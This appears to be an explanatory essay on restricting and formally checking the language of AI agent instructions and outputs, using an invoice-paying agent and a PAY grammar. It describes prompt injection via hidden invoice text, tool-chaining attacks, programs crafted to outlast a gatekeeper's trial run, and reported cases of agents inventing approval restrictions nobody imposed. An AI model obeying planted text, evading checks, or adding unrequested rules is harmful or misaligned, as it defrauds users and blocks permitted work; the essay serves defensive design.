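# Restricting the language of AI instructions so that people can review them fully

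## What is restricted and what counts as full review

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, for example to send an email, make a payment or run a command on a computer. It uses each result to choose its next step. Its actions depend on the instructions a company writes for it, the other text it reads while it works, and its own earlier plans and notes.

One proposal for keeping agents under human control is to restrict the form of these instructions enough that a person can check every one of them. The company could require a simplified language, cap the length, or make the agent state each action in a fixed format. Any of these restrictions will rule out some useful instructions, so the proposal's merit depends on whether the extra checking is worth the lost work.

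Suppose a company wants an agent to pay its suppliers. It might start with a paragraph of English:

> Pay supplier invoices as they arrive by email. Check each one against the order first. Small differences are fine, but ask Maria about anything unusual, and don't pay earlier than you have to.

A new employee could follow that instruction, but a reviewer would struggle to list in advance the payments it allows, because "small" and "unusual" mean whatever the agent takes them to mean. The company could instead give the agent a single operation, PAY(supplier, amount, date). The supplier must be a name on an approved list, the amount is in euros and the date is a calendar day. The agent writes PAY(Hartmann Paper, 1240.00, 2026-12-15), and an ordinary payment program makes the payment.

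The paragraph is given to the model as input and covers the whole task. After reading the email and the order, the model outputs the PAY line. Whoever approves that line knows which payment will go out, but cannot tell from it whether Hartmann Paper delivered any paper.

### Where an agent's instructions come from

The paragraph about Maria would normally go in the system prompt, the standing text that a developer places before everything else the model reads. The term "AI-facing instruction" also covers any other text or data that directs an agent's actions, whoever or whatever wrote it.

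Agents that write software also load instruction files, with names like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the start of each session. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 of these files from 1,925 software projects. The median length ranged from about 335 words for one vendor's agent to 535 for another's, or about a page. The files are harder to read than newspapers, with median scores between 42 and 51 on a standard readability scale where newspapers score 60 to 70. Developers keep adding to them in small pieces and seldom delete anything.

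Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, call such files "executable policy" because a machine acts on the prose. Compilers and tests reject a lot of faulty code before anyone looks at it, but nothing comparable exists for English instructions, so human review is the main safeguard. Of the 2,870 changes to instruction files that they examined, 71.9% received no substantive review, even though the sample included only changes that had drawn at least one comment from a person or bot other than the author. This may be partly because 69% of the changes were part of a larger change, usually to code, and the reviewers looked at the code.

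Tool descriptions are easier to overlook. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting models to tools. *Tools* (2026), part of the protocol's specification, gives each tool a name, a prose description and a schema that formally states which inputs the tool takes. The model reads the description to work out when to use the tool, so whoever runs the tool, possibly an outside company, writes some of the agent's instructions.

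Tool definitions can add up to a lot of text. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (November 2025) describes an example setup in which 58 tools take up about 55,000 tokens (word fragments) before the user types anything, and reports that the company had seen definitions reach 134,000 tokens. Anthropic's remedy is a search function that loads only the definitions a task needs. The model then reads less in each run, but a reviewer who wants to cover everything the agent might load still has to read the whole library.

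Other agents send messages too. A warehouse agent might tell the payment agent that a delivery has arrived, and the payment agent would act on it.

Finally, agents write instructions for themselves, including in the summaries they use to hand a task on. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) found that some of these summaries contained restrictions that neither the rules nor the user had imposed. In 46 of 64 cases traced back through the record, the agent had already linked the action with a need for approval in its earlier reasoning. Often this was only a guess, such as "I might need approval", which the agent then stated as a rule in the summary.

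Hostile text can get in by the same routes. In prompt injection, someone plants text in material an agent reads, and the agent treats it as an instruction. A fraudster could send the payment agent an invoice with white text on a white page telling it to treat the sender as an approved supplier. In October 2026 Sublime Security, an email security company, described an invoice fraud campaign that had added prompt injection aimed at email AI agents. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that this works because a language model predicts the next token from all the text so far and enforces no boundary between instructions and data. He thinks there may never be a complete fix.

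If any text an agent reads can work as an instruction, then reviewing every instruction would mean checking every email before the agent opens it. A company that did this would save little or no work by having the agent pay its invoices. A workable version of the proposal has to focus on something narrower, such as the actions an agent can take after it has read the email.

### Language, length and format

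A restricted language has a fixed grammar and a fixed meaning, and its designers deliberately make it less expressive than English or a general programming language. The invoice company might allow PAY, a way to list several payments, and a condition such as "if the invoice matches the order". Nobody can write "small differences are fine" in such a language. A program called a recognizer can test whether a given text belongs to the language. But even if every line of a plan is clear, no accounts clerk will read the whole plan if it is 4,000 lines long.

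A size limit deals with that problem, but a short instruction can still be hard to review. "Pay whatever Maria approved last week" is six words long, and nobody can check it without going through Maria's email. Technical settings can be just as short and harder to understand. Yang and colleagues quote a reviewer who objected to a setting that let an agent run any "cat" command, which prints the contents of a file. The reviewer pointed out that the agent might use this seemingly harmless command to print the project's secrets file and send the contents to the model's provider.

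No one knows the right length limit, either. Common advice is to keep a CLAUDE.md file under about 300 lines, but *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) notes that no controlled comparison supports this. Developers do not always follow the advice. The longest file flagged in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) has 1,477 lines.

The third restriction is a structured action format, in which the agent must state each action as a named operation with typed fields. PAY is one such operation. Another is "execute_sql", an example tool in the Model Context Protocol specification. It has two fields, a region and a query, and the query can be any text in SQL, a language for working with databases. The format therefore allows any SQL query, including one that deletes the customer records.

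Stricter fields help, but they still leave some things unspecified. Anthropic points out that a schema can require a due date without specifying its format, and that it cannot express which combinations of values make sense. For the invoice agent, 03/04/2026 is a valid date, but an American would read it as 4 March and a German as 3 April.

So the restrictions have to be combined. A version of PAY that a person could realistically check would have one way to write a date, a closed list of suppliers, a limit on the amount and a maximum number of payments per batch.

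### Review by item and review by language

"A person can check all of them" has two meanings, and they call for different restrictions.

In review by item, a person reads and understands every instruction that the agent uses. If the agent proposes thirty payments a day, someone reads thirty PAY lines a day. The work grows with the number of payments, and it counts as review only if the reader stays attentive through the last line. Similarly, the Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that the user see the inputs before the call is sent.

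In review by language, someone checks in advance every instruction that the language permits, either one at a time or in classes. Checking them one at a time is usually impractical, even for a command as simple as PAY. With 200 approved suppliers, amounts up to €10,000 in whole cents and any date in the coming year, PAY allows 200 × 1,000,000 × 365 instructions, or 73 billion. They can be reviewed as a class because all of them move at most €10,000 to a company that the finance department has already approved. The reviewer can ask what the worst permitted instruction would do, and then what a full batch of them would do, since a language that permits one bad payment may also permit fifty in a row. If the company can accept those outcomes, nobody has to repeat the review until the language, the supplier list or one of the limits changes.

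Review by language takes less effort than reading each instruction, but it gives a different result. It limits the damage the agent can do, but it cannot reveal that the agent is about to pay Hartmann Paper €2,140 on a bill for €1,240, because the language allows both payments. A person who reads that PAY line next to the invoice might catch the mistake, but would not learn from it what the agent could propose next week.

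The second kind of review is impossible for instructions written in English, because no reviewer can list every request an English paragraph might contain or sort the possibilities into classes that cover them all. Review by item is still possible if the text is short enough, but it is unclear what the reader learns from it.

### Reading an instruction and predicting its effect

A person can understand every word of an instruction and still be wrong about what the agent will do. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, measured how often agents follow their instructions. They matched instruction files from 268 software projects with 6,541 changes that agents had made while those files were in force, and used a language model to write a small test program for each instruction whose effects would be visible in the code. This let them test 2,053 instructions.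 Agents followed 54.4% of these instructions every time they applied and never followed 37.3%.

The figures for single instructions are not very reliable. Half of the instructions applied to three changes or fewer, and about a quarter applied to only one. One of the researchers also inspected a sample of the test programs and found that only 71.3% tested what the instruction asked for, so some instructions may well be in the "never" group because of a faulty test. The overall split looks more reliable, since 86.2% of the instructions that applied at least five times were still either always followed or never followed. A reviewer who read every file carefully would have known what the developers wanted, but could easily have been wrong about a third of what they would get.

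Sentences that look harmless can also have unintended effects. In some of the tests in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, the system prompt included the sentence "Some actions need approval," which a reviewer would be unlikely to object to. When the researchers replaced it with a sentence that limited approval to cases where the rules or the user's request called for it, the share of summaries with invented restrictions fell from 5.0% to 1.8%, and the number of runs in which agents asked for unnecessary approval fell from 278 to 112 out of 1,920. The models in this test, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, are small, and larger ones may be less sensitive to wording. Even so, the researchers needed thousands of runs to measure the sentence's effect.

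PAY largely avoids this problem because the program that executes it is not a language model. Given the same data, the same line always produces the same bank transfer. But the data it refers to is still uncertain. "Hartmann Paper" stands for an entry in a supplier database, and if someone changed the bank account in that entry last week, the PAY line looks the same but the money goes to a different account.

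This suggests that the restriction is most useful when applied to the model's output. Writing the system prompt in simple, rigid sentences would make it easier to read, but a language model would still be interpreting it, with all the uncertainty that Voria and colleagues measured.

### Alignment, review and formal checking

The proposal is one way to manage the risks of AI systems. In *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, von Hippel and Miyazono distinguish three strategies. Alignment means getting the system to understand what people want so that it can decide for them. Human review means making sure that a person understands and approves everything the system produces. In the third strategy, which they call formalization, people specify objective properties that the output must have and then check the output for them.

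They doubt that human review can keep pace with what AI models produce. By their account, AI laboratories mostly expect the complexity of this output to grow exponentially, beyond what any human could review, and commercial pressure will discourage companies from waiting for human reviewers. They see more promise in formal checks, particularly for structured outputs and tool calls, which already have a definite form. They are judging where the industry is heading and do not measure it. Four of the five startup founders they surveyed still had people reviewing code, but a sample of five is too small to show much.

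Restricting the language partly answers this doubt. Reviewers fall behind when an agent can produce output of any length and complexity. If the language strictly limits both, the output doesn't get harder to read as models improve, so review by item stays feasible for longer. Review by language is closer to the formal strategy, since people review the rules once and a program checks each instruction against them. Commercial pressure is still a problem, because a company that won't wait for a reviewer may be just as unwilling to accept an agent that can only write PAY instructions.

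No single field has worked out this proposal, so its parts come from four. Language-theoretic security, or langsec, treats the inputs a program accepts as a formal language and looks for attacks in the code that reads them. Von Hippel and Miyazono knew of only one earlier study that had looked at language models in this way. Work on defences against prompt injection supplies the idea of limiting an agent's actions with ordinary, predictable software, which David C recommends over relying on filters for malicious text. Usable security studies how people behave when software asks them to make a security decision, so it is relevant to whether the person reading the PAY lines is really reviewing them. Early alignment theory, the oldest of the four, took up the problem of controlling a machine more capable than its overseers well before language models could pay invoices.

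## Treating instructions as a formal language

Langsec predates today's language models and deals with ordinary software. Certain file formats and network protocols keep producing security holes, however often programmers patch them. In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) concluded that this happens because many of these formats and protocols are too complex for any program to reliably tell valid input from invalid input.

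In formal language theory, a language is a set of strings, and a string is a sequence of characters. A grammar is a finite list of rules that generates exactly the strings in the set. The valid inputs to a program therefore form a language, even if nobody has written down its grammar, and the code that accepts or rejects inputs is a recognizer for that language. A good recognizer accepts every string in the language and nothing else, and it always stops with an answer. When programmers write their checks by hand, the checks often end up scattered through the code, and nobody can say exactly which strings get through.

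LangSec (2026), the field's annual workshop, argues that any program that processes input is an interpreter, and that the input is the program it runs. This description fits an agent well, though it sounds strange when applied to a web form.

It is hard to say how many software vulnerabilities this explains. In a keynote at LangSec (2021), Kathleen Fisher cited an estimate from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that 80% of the issues in a large public database of vulnerabilities involve failures to validate input. That figure includes cases where a programmer forgot a check, so it doesn't show that complex languages are to blame. *Curing the Vulnerable Parser* (Bratus, Hermerschmidt and colleagues, 2017) counts 850 entries in the database for XML, a common data format, and 96 for JSON, a simpler one. Of the XML entries, 216 involved a feature that lets a document make a program fetch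 other files before the program has finished checking the document. But XML is also older, and the counts don't adjust for how much software uses each format.

### A grammar for the invoice agent

The invoice company can define the whole language of its payment instructions in a few lines. Text in quotation marks must appear exactly as written, and a vertical bar means "or".

```
BATCH    = 1 to 30 PAYMENTs, one per line
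PAYMENT  = "PAY(" SUPPLIER ", " AMOUNT ", " DATE ")"
SUPPLIER = "Hartmann Paper" | "Lindqvist Freight" | "Osei Cleaning"
AMOUNT   = EUROS "." DIGIT DIGIT
EUROS    = "0" | 1 to 4 DIGITs, the first of them not "0"
DATE     = "2026-12-" DAY
DAY      = "01" | "02" | ... | "31"
DIGIT    = "0" | "1" | ... | "9"
```

The rules here cover three suppliers and one month, so the company would issue a new DATE rule for January. This version permits 3 × 1,000,000 × 31 different payments, or 93 million.

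Suppose the agent writes PAY(Hartmann Paper, 1240.00, 2026-12-15). The recognizer reads from left to right:

1. The first four characters are "PAY(", as the grammar requires.
2. The next characters match one of the three supplier names, and a comma and a space follow.
3. "1240" has four digits and doesn't start with a zero. After it come a point, two more digits, a comma and a space.
4. The date starts with "2026-12-", and "15" is on the list of days.
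5. The bracket closes and the input ends, so the recognizer accepts the line. It hands the payment program a record with a supplier, an amount and a date.

Suppose that Hartmann Paper's invoice gives the amount as 1.240, a common German way to write one thousand two hundred and forty, and the agent copies it. In PAY(Hartmann Paper, 1.240, 2026-12-15), the recognizer reads "1" as the euros and "24" as the cents. The grammar allows only a comma next, but the next character is "0", so the recognizer rejects the line and it never reaches the payment program. Nobody had to foresee this mistake, because the grammar describes what the company allows and excludes everything else.

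A grammar can do only part of the checking. Sassaman and colleagues distinguish between whether an input is well formed and whether it is a legal next step, given what the program has already done. A second PAY line for the same bill is well formed. To catch it, the payment program has to keep a record of the bills it has paid.

### The Chomsky hierarchy

In the 1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky ranked grammars by how much they can express. Each class in the table includes the ones above it and needs a more powerful recognizer. The computing resources listed are for the worst case in each class.

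| Class | Example | What the recognizer needs | Cost of recognition | Can a program always tell whether two grammars are equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | The PAY grammar | A fixed amount of memory | Proportional to the input's length | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | JSON, or sums with nested brackets | A stack, which tracks what is still open | Proportional to the input's length | Yes |
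| General context-free | Palindromes such as "abba" | A stack and the ability to try alternatives | Up to about the cube of the length with standard methods | No |
| Context-sensitive | A message that begins by stating its own length | Memory proportional to the input | Exponential with known general methods | No |
| Recursively enumerable | Computer programs that eventually stop | Unlimited memory (a Turing machine) | May never finish | No |

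The 2011 report treats "deterministic" and "unambiguous" grammars as the same thing, which is slightly wrong. Every deterministic context-free language has an unambiguous grammar, but some languages with unambiguous grammars are not deterministic. The language of even-length palindromes is an example, because a deterministic pushdown automaton reading from left to right cannot detect the middle.

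Ambiguity is easy to introduce. Suppose the company adds conditions to its language and the agent writes "if the invoice matches, then if it is due, pay it, else ask Maria". The "else" could belong to either "if", so Maria could be asked about invoices that don't match or about matching invoices that aren't due yet. Brackets or an "end if" would remove the ambiguity.

Length fields cause trouble for a different reason. A computer can check one almost instantly, but the programmer has to remember to compare it with another part of the message. In the Heartbleed bug of 2014, a message contained a second message, and each had its own length field. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, didn't check that the two lengths agreed, so an attacker could make it return up to about 65,000 bytes from the server's memory.

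The practical advice is to use the weakest class that will do the job. Sassaman and colleagues treat computing power as a privilege that designers should grant sparingly, because an attacker who controls the input also gets whatever power the recognizer has. Weak recognizers are also easier to reason about. Bratus told Farrow (2020), in *Interview with Sergey Bratus*, that other engineers design for known conditions, such as a certain wind speed for a bridge, but a parser (a recognizer that also works out the input's structure) has to withstand any input. Bratus calls context-free languages a "sweet spot" where mathematics can still predict what the parser will do. PAY is simpler than that, but if the company wanted to nest conditions to any depth, it would need the class in the second row of the table.

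### When two programs read the same line

Two grammars are equivalent if they generate the same strings. This matters to the invoice company because at least two programs will read each PAY line. One checks it and perhaps shows it to a clerk, and another makes the payment. If they read the line differently, the bank carries out a different payment from the one the clerk approved.

A similar problem occurred with the certificates that prove a website's identity. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, by Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, describes how programs differed in reading a certificate that contained several names. OpenSSL returned only the first name, while Internet Explorer also accepted the names of two banks later in the certificate. A certificate authority could therefore check a name that belonged to an attacker and sign a certificate that browsers would accept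 for a bank.

For the two simplest classes, a program can determine whether two grammars are equivalent. For the others, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure gives the right answer in every case. Testing may find differences, but it can't prove that none remain.

Another advantage of regular grammars is that a program can check whether one grammar permits only what another permits. If the company tightens its PAY grammar, it can therefore confirm automatically that the new version permits only instructions the reviewer has already approved. No program can do this for all deterministic context-free grammars, although a program can check whether two of them define the same language.

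Disagreements between parsers are still common. At LangSec (2026), Justin Applegate and Andreas Kellas presented a tool that compares three implementations of pickle, a Python format that developers often use to save machine-learning models. The tool found 14 new discrepancies, four of which could let a malicious file past security scanners. Tool calls have the same problem. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) tested 17 parser and validator configurations and found that most pairs disagree on some inputs, so the program that checks a call and the program that executes it may read it differently. People and models can also read the same file differently, for instance when it contains characters that are invisible to people but are part of the model's input.

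But equivalence isn't quite enough, because two programs could accept the same dates and still read 03/04/2026 differently, one as March 4 and the other as April 3. The safest arrangement is for one program to parse the PAY line and pass the resulting record to everything else, including the clerk's screen.

### Weird machines

Every program has states that its designers planned for and many others that it can reach when something goes wrong. Carefully crafted input can push a program through a series of these unplanned states. The input then acts as a program running on a kind of computer that nobody meant to build, which security researchers call a weird machine.

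Von Hippel and Miyazono expect attackers to do something similar with an agent's tools. Each tool may work as intended, but text planted in an email could lead the model to call several of them in a harmful order. The comparison is loose, because a language model that obeys an email hasn't entered a broken state. Still, an agent that can only write PAY lines gives an attacker far fewer actions to combine than one that has email, a shell and a database.

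Bratus and colleagues recommend that a program recognize its whole input before acting on any of it, to keep crafted input from controlling the program. Suppose the agent submits a batch of thirty payments and line 17 is invalid. A program that pays as it reads will have sent sixteen payments by the time it finds the error. If someone then fixes the line and resubmits the batch, those sixteen payments may go out twice. A program that follows the rule pays nobody until all thirty lines have passed.

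The same researchers warn against "sanitizing" input, which means removing the dangerous parts and accepting the rest. Whether an input is safe depends on all of it, and a repair can introduce a new problem. For example, a filter in Internet Explorer 8 that rewrote suspicious web pages made some safe pages vulnerable.

Full recognition doesn't help much if the language is too powerful. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as code on Ethereum, a blockchain that executes programs. Someone drained its money with a valid program that passed every input check. Nobody can write a general check for such programs, because no procedure can predict what an arbitrary program will do.

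### Postel's principle

In his specification of TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, Jon Postel told programmers to be conservative in what they do and "liberal in what you accept from others". Strict recognition goes against this early internet advice, which helped software from different makers work together. Sassaman and colleagues object that the advice also led programs to handle malformed messages differently, which attackers can exploit.

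In *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012) mostly blame people who misread Postel. Under an early version of the principle, programs should tolerate technical errors only "where the meaning is still clear". But nobody can judge that from one message alone, because it depends on which other messages the sender might have meant. One lenient payment program might read 1.240 as €1.24 and another as €1,240, and each programmer could think the meaning was clear.

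Their replacement begins "Be definite about what you accept." It still allows some tolerance. For example, a program shouldn't crash because it receives an unknown error code in a fixed-length field, since the code doesn't affect how the program reads the rest of the message. The criticism has also reached the internet's standards bodies. *The Harmful Consequences of the Robustness Principle* (Thomson, 2018) was a draft of what later became an official document in the Internet Architecture Board's series.

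On the open internet, a strict recognizer may reject a message and cut off a stranger with old software. But the invoice company's own agent writes the PAY lines, so the recognizer can return an error message and the agent can try again. Von Hippel and Miyazono recommend this for any parser that reads a model's output. Retrying is risky, however, because an agent told that 1.240 has too many decimals might "correct" it to 1.24, which the recognizer will accept.

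### Structured outputs and tool calls

Von Hippel and Miyazono apply langsec to tool calls and structured outputs. With structured outputs, the developer has the model return data in a fixed shape, such as a JSON object with a name and an age, so that ordinary software can read it. For both tool calls and structured outputs, a program has to recognize a string before acting on it.

To find out how common these features are, they asked Maitai, a company that hosts language models and routes requests to them, to analyse its traffic. About 21.2% of requests involved structured outputs and 32.7% involved tool calls. Few involved both, so roughly half involved at least one. These figures cover only one company's customers and date from 2025 or earlier, and the share of tool calls may well be higher now that agents are so common.

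Von Hippel and Miyazono surveyed five founders of AI startups backed by Y Combinator, a large startup investor. Four used structured outputs or small specialized languages, but only one had written a custom parser. Four had security concerns, and none let AI change their live systems without a person involved. The founders were reached through Y Combinator's private network, so even a larger sample might not have represented the industry. A founder outside the survey described a much less cautious system, in which a model rewrote code whenever the code crashed, and the new version went live after passing a single test.

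They find two weaknesses in current practice. First, many structured-output tools don't guarantee the structure. The developer asks the model for JSON, tries to parse whatever comes back, and may end up with an object whose fields are empty. Second, tools often run on the same server as the rest of the application, with nothing to contain them.

The "execute_sql" tool from the Model Context Protocol specification shows what langsec would change. It accepts any SQL query, but an invoice agent might need only to look up orders. Robert Hansen and Meredith Patterson had worked out a solution for ordinary web applications by 2005. Their tool, Dejector, starts with a list of the queries an application needs. It removes every rule from the SQL grammar that none of them uses and builds a recognizer from what remains. If no query on the list deletes anything, the smaller language cannot express a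 deletion. The recognizer depends on one version of the database's parser, so a company using Dejector would have to rebuild it after upgrading the database.

Some rules don't fit into a grammar for single calls. Von Hippel and Miyazono suggest that a developer might want the database tool never to delete data and the weather tool to make no more than 100 queries per second. A smaller language can enforce the ban on deletion, but something else has to count the weather queries, because each one is harmless on its own and the recognizer would accept them all.

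A developer can also apply the grammar while the model is writing. Language models produce text one token at a time, so software can track the position in the grammar and block every token that would break it. The model then can't produce an invalid PAY line, although it can still produce a valid line that is wrong.

### In front of the model or behind it

All of this assumes that someone can write a grammar of valid inputs, but nobody can write a useful one for a language model. The model takes any text, so a recognizer for its valid inputs would reject nothing. The company wants a grammar that accepts only prompts that lead to acceptable behaviour, and no known grammar does this.

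O'Connor (2026) makes the stronger claim in *CBCL* that deciding whether an arbitrary message in natural language will cause harm means solving undecidable problems. This is true of an agent that can run any code. It is less convincing for one that reads an email, writes at most thirty PAY lines and stops, because anyone can run that finite computation and see what happens. The difficulty with the second agent is practical, since there are far too many possible emails to try and no theory predicts the model's response from the wording.

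So the recognizer has to go either before the model, to limit what the model reads, or after it, to limit what the model's output can do. O'Connor designed a language for messages between agents, with eight basic message types such as "ask" and "tell". Agents can teach each other new vocabulary while they work, but new definitions can't refer back to themselves, exceed fixed size limits or redefine the basic types. O'Connor proved in Lean, a proof-checking language, that these restrictions keep the language deterministic context-free however much vocabulary the agents add.

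O'Connor compares CBCL with the Model Context Protocol and rates the protocol as computationally unbounded. The comparison is uneven because the protocol's rating includes whatever its tools can do, while CBCL's guarantee covers only the parsing and expansion of messages, not tools. A warehouse agent could still send the payment agent a correctly formed CBCL message about a delivery that never arrived.

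Emails from suppliers are harder to restrict than messages between a company's own agents. The company could put a program in front of the model that extracts a supplier number, an amount and a due date from each invoice and discards the rest, so that hidden text never reaches the model. But if an ordinary program could read every supplier's invoices reliably, the company would have little need for a language model to pay them.

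Checking input with a recognizer also doesn't validate the output. Bratus and colleagues argue that in conventional software, a program's output belongs to a different language from its input, and that checking one provides little information about the other. Poll (2018) divides input flaws into those that arise when a program processes its input and those that arise when it forwards input to another system. Much of the langsec literature deals with the first kind. An agent that turns a supplier's email into a payment instruction is closer to the second, so langsec has less ready-made advice for it.

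Researchers also disagree about what should make a system trust a piece of text. Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus hold that trust should depend on recognition and never on where the data came from. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes the most principled defences against prompt injection as those that classify data by its source instead of inspecting its content. These positions can both be right, because the first suits ordinary programs and the second suits language models. An ordinary program can check every character of a PAY line, so it doesn't matter who wrote the line. No such check exists when a language model reads an email, so the company's best option is to distrust all email from outside, however harmless it looks. A fraudulent email can still influence which of the 93 million valid payments the agent proposes, but the recognizer will reject any output that isn't a valid payment.

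## Choosing a language weak enough to check

The PAY grammar cannot express much. Eventually the invoice company will want its agent to split a large bill into instalments, or to hold a payment until a credit note arrives. The quickest way to allow this is to let the agent write short Python programs that call the payment system. But Python is Turing-complete, meaning it can express any computation, which limits what anyone can learn about a program before running it.

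### "Solve this puzzle, then open the safe"

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper who reads the code of each one to decide whether it may run. No program may open a certain locked safe. Suppose the assistant submits a program that tries the possible answers to a puzzle one after another and opens the safe if it finds one that works. If there are infinitely many possible answers and none works, the program searches forever and the safe stays shut. The program is therefore safe to run exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

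The gatekeeper may know the answer to a particular puzzle, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method works for all of them. Suppose someone had a checker that could correctly tell whether any program would eventually stop. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the checker predicts it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts it will loop. The prediction is wrong either way, so no such checker exists. A gatekeeper who could always tell whether a puzzle program was safe would have solved this problem, known as the halting problem, so that gatekeeper can't exist either.

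In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. According to Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program in a Turing-complete language whether it has such a property. *Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) gives the example of whether an agent stays within its refund limit, which would matter to the invoice company.

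The theorem only concerns what programs do, so a checker can still tell whether a program's text contains the word "pay" or exceeds fifty lines. Behaviour is also easy to check in many cases. For example, a program with no access to the payment system can't pay anyone, so the gatekeeper can approve it at once.

But a puzzle program needn't look suspicious. One of Pérez-Acle's examples goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. A programmer could read and understand every line in a minute. Computers have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception, so the program would pass any test a company could afford to run.

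AI has settled several famous problems in 2026, so examples like this one can go out of date quickly. Goldbach's conjecture still seems to be open as of early December. In October, Li and Liu (2026) proved a weaker result in *6 powers of 2 in the Linnik–Goldbach problem*, that every sufficiently large even number is the sum of two primes and at most six powers of two. In November, Qazaqzeh and Rawashdeh (2026) presented a proof of the whole conjecture in *An Elementary Proof of the Binary Goldbach Conjecture*, while noting that the conjecture is officially still open and that many earlier "proofs" remain unverified. If their proof holds up, the gatekeeper can approve this program, but an assistant could build another around a different open problem.

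### What a gatekeeper can confirm

Pérez-Acle gives the gatekeeper two rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden ones. Each verdict needs evidence that a machine can check in a finite time. The gatekeeper knows the rules exactly, can read all the code and has unlimited time to look for evidence. Even so, most of the answers are negative:

| Rule | Can the gatekeeper eventually confirm every violation? | Can the gatekeeper eventually confirm every case of compliance? |
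|---|---|---|
| Safety: never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality: publish the same report whichever of two secret memos the program receives | No | No |
| Response: eventually answer every customer | No | No |

To check safety, the gatekeeper can run the program and watch the safe. If the safe opens, the program has violated safety, and nothing it does later can undo that. But if the safe is still shut after a million steps, it might open on the next one, so watching can't prove that the program is safe.

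Confidentiality is harder to check. Some leaks are obvious because the two reports differ in their first line. But if one report breaks off partway, an observer can't tell whether the program has stopped publishing or is just slow. An observer also can't confirm or refute the response rule, since answering today's customer doesn't show that tomorrow's will be answered, and a customer who is still waiting may yet get an answer.

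In general, a gatekeeper can confirm that a program complies with a rule only if a finite record of what the program has visibly done can establish compliance, and nothing the program does afterwards can revoke it. Pérez-Acle therefore advises writing a rule, where possible, as something the program must do, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. The invoice company could require every program to log an order number as its first action. It could confirm this from a short record, but it still couldn't confirm that the program would never overpay.

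### Longer rulebooks and time limits

Adding more rules still leaves some safe programs unapproved. Pérez-Acle proves that any rulebook that makes no mistakes and takes n bits to write down will fail to approve a safe program of about n bits. This program searches for evidence that would make the rulebook approve the program's own code, and opens the safe if it finds any. If the rulebook approved the program, the safe would open and the approval would be a mistake. So an error-free rulebook never approves it, the search never ends, and the safe stays shut. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple rulebooks, and none of them was approved or opened the safe in 100,000 steps.

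No company would miss a program like that. But every set of safety rules that never approves an unsafe program also fails to approve infinitely many safe ones, some of which could be useful.

A time limit helps more. If the company stops every program after an hour, the gatekeeper can first run each one for an hour in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions have no outside effects, and see whether it tries to open the safe. This always gives an answer, but there may be no quicker way to get one. A program can run the gatekeeper's own check on itself and, if the check finishes early enough, use the remaining time to do the opposite of what the check predicts. Any check that is always faster than the sandbox must therefore sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer.

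Pérez-Acle tested this on eight gatekeepers by writing a program to defeat each one at time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that ran the program for the full time was right at every limit. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that ran it for half the time and one that searched the code for the forbidden command.

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a gatekeeper could follow any program until it stopped or repeated an earlier state. This is rarely practical, because a program with only 100 bits of memory can have about 10³⁰ states.

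Ordinary programs are much easier to check. Pérez-Acle generated 200,000 random programs at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and found that 1.6% of the 2.2 million were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an eight-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test 2.9% and a 32-step test 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. The confidentiality test also wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of compliant programs, and running it longer didn't help. These programs published the same endless report at different speeds depending on the memo, so one copy was always ahead when the test stopped.

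These figures describe random strings of instructions, which are unlike the code a language model writes, and Pérez-Acle doesn't offer them as estimates for real agents. They suggest that a short trial run will catch many accidents. But it offers little protection against prompt injection, because an attacker who knows how long the trial lasts can have the agent write a program that waits longer.

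### Ten rules and 47 million steps

A size limit would not solve the problem, even though a short program has less room to hide anything. The Goldbach program is already short, and much shorter ones can be just as hard to predict.

The Busy Beaver problem asks how long a very small program can run before it stops. It uses Turing machines, which read and write symbols on an endless tape. Here is a complete machine with five states:

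| State | If the tape shows 0 | If the tape shows 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, stay in B |
| C | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, stay in D |
| E | write 1, move right, stop | write 0, move left, go to A |

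The machine starts in state A on a tape full of zeros. It writes a 1, moves right and switches to state B, where it reads another zero, writes a 1 and moves right again. Anyone can follow these steps with a pencil, but the machine takes 47,176,870 of them to stop. If someone added "then open the safe" at the end, any test that ran for fewer steps would finish before reaching that instruction.

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found this machine in 1989. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that no other five-state machine runs longer before stopping. The proof had to determine whether each of about 17 trillion possible machines ever stops, and some of them needed their own arguments.

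A size limit makes the number of programs finite, so a correct list of verdicts must exist, but it is hard to find. A published machine with 27 states searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and stops if it finds one. Anyone reviewing every 27-state machine to decide whether it stops would have to settle the conjecture.

### Giving up general-purpose code

All these impossibility results depend on the language being able to express any computation. The invoice company doesn't need most of those computations, so it can use a more limited language.

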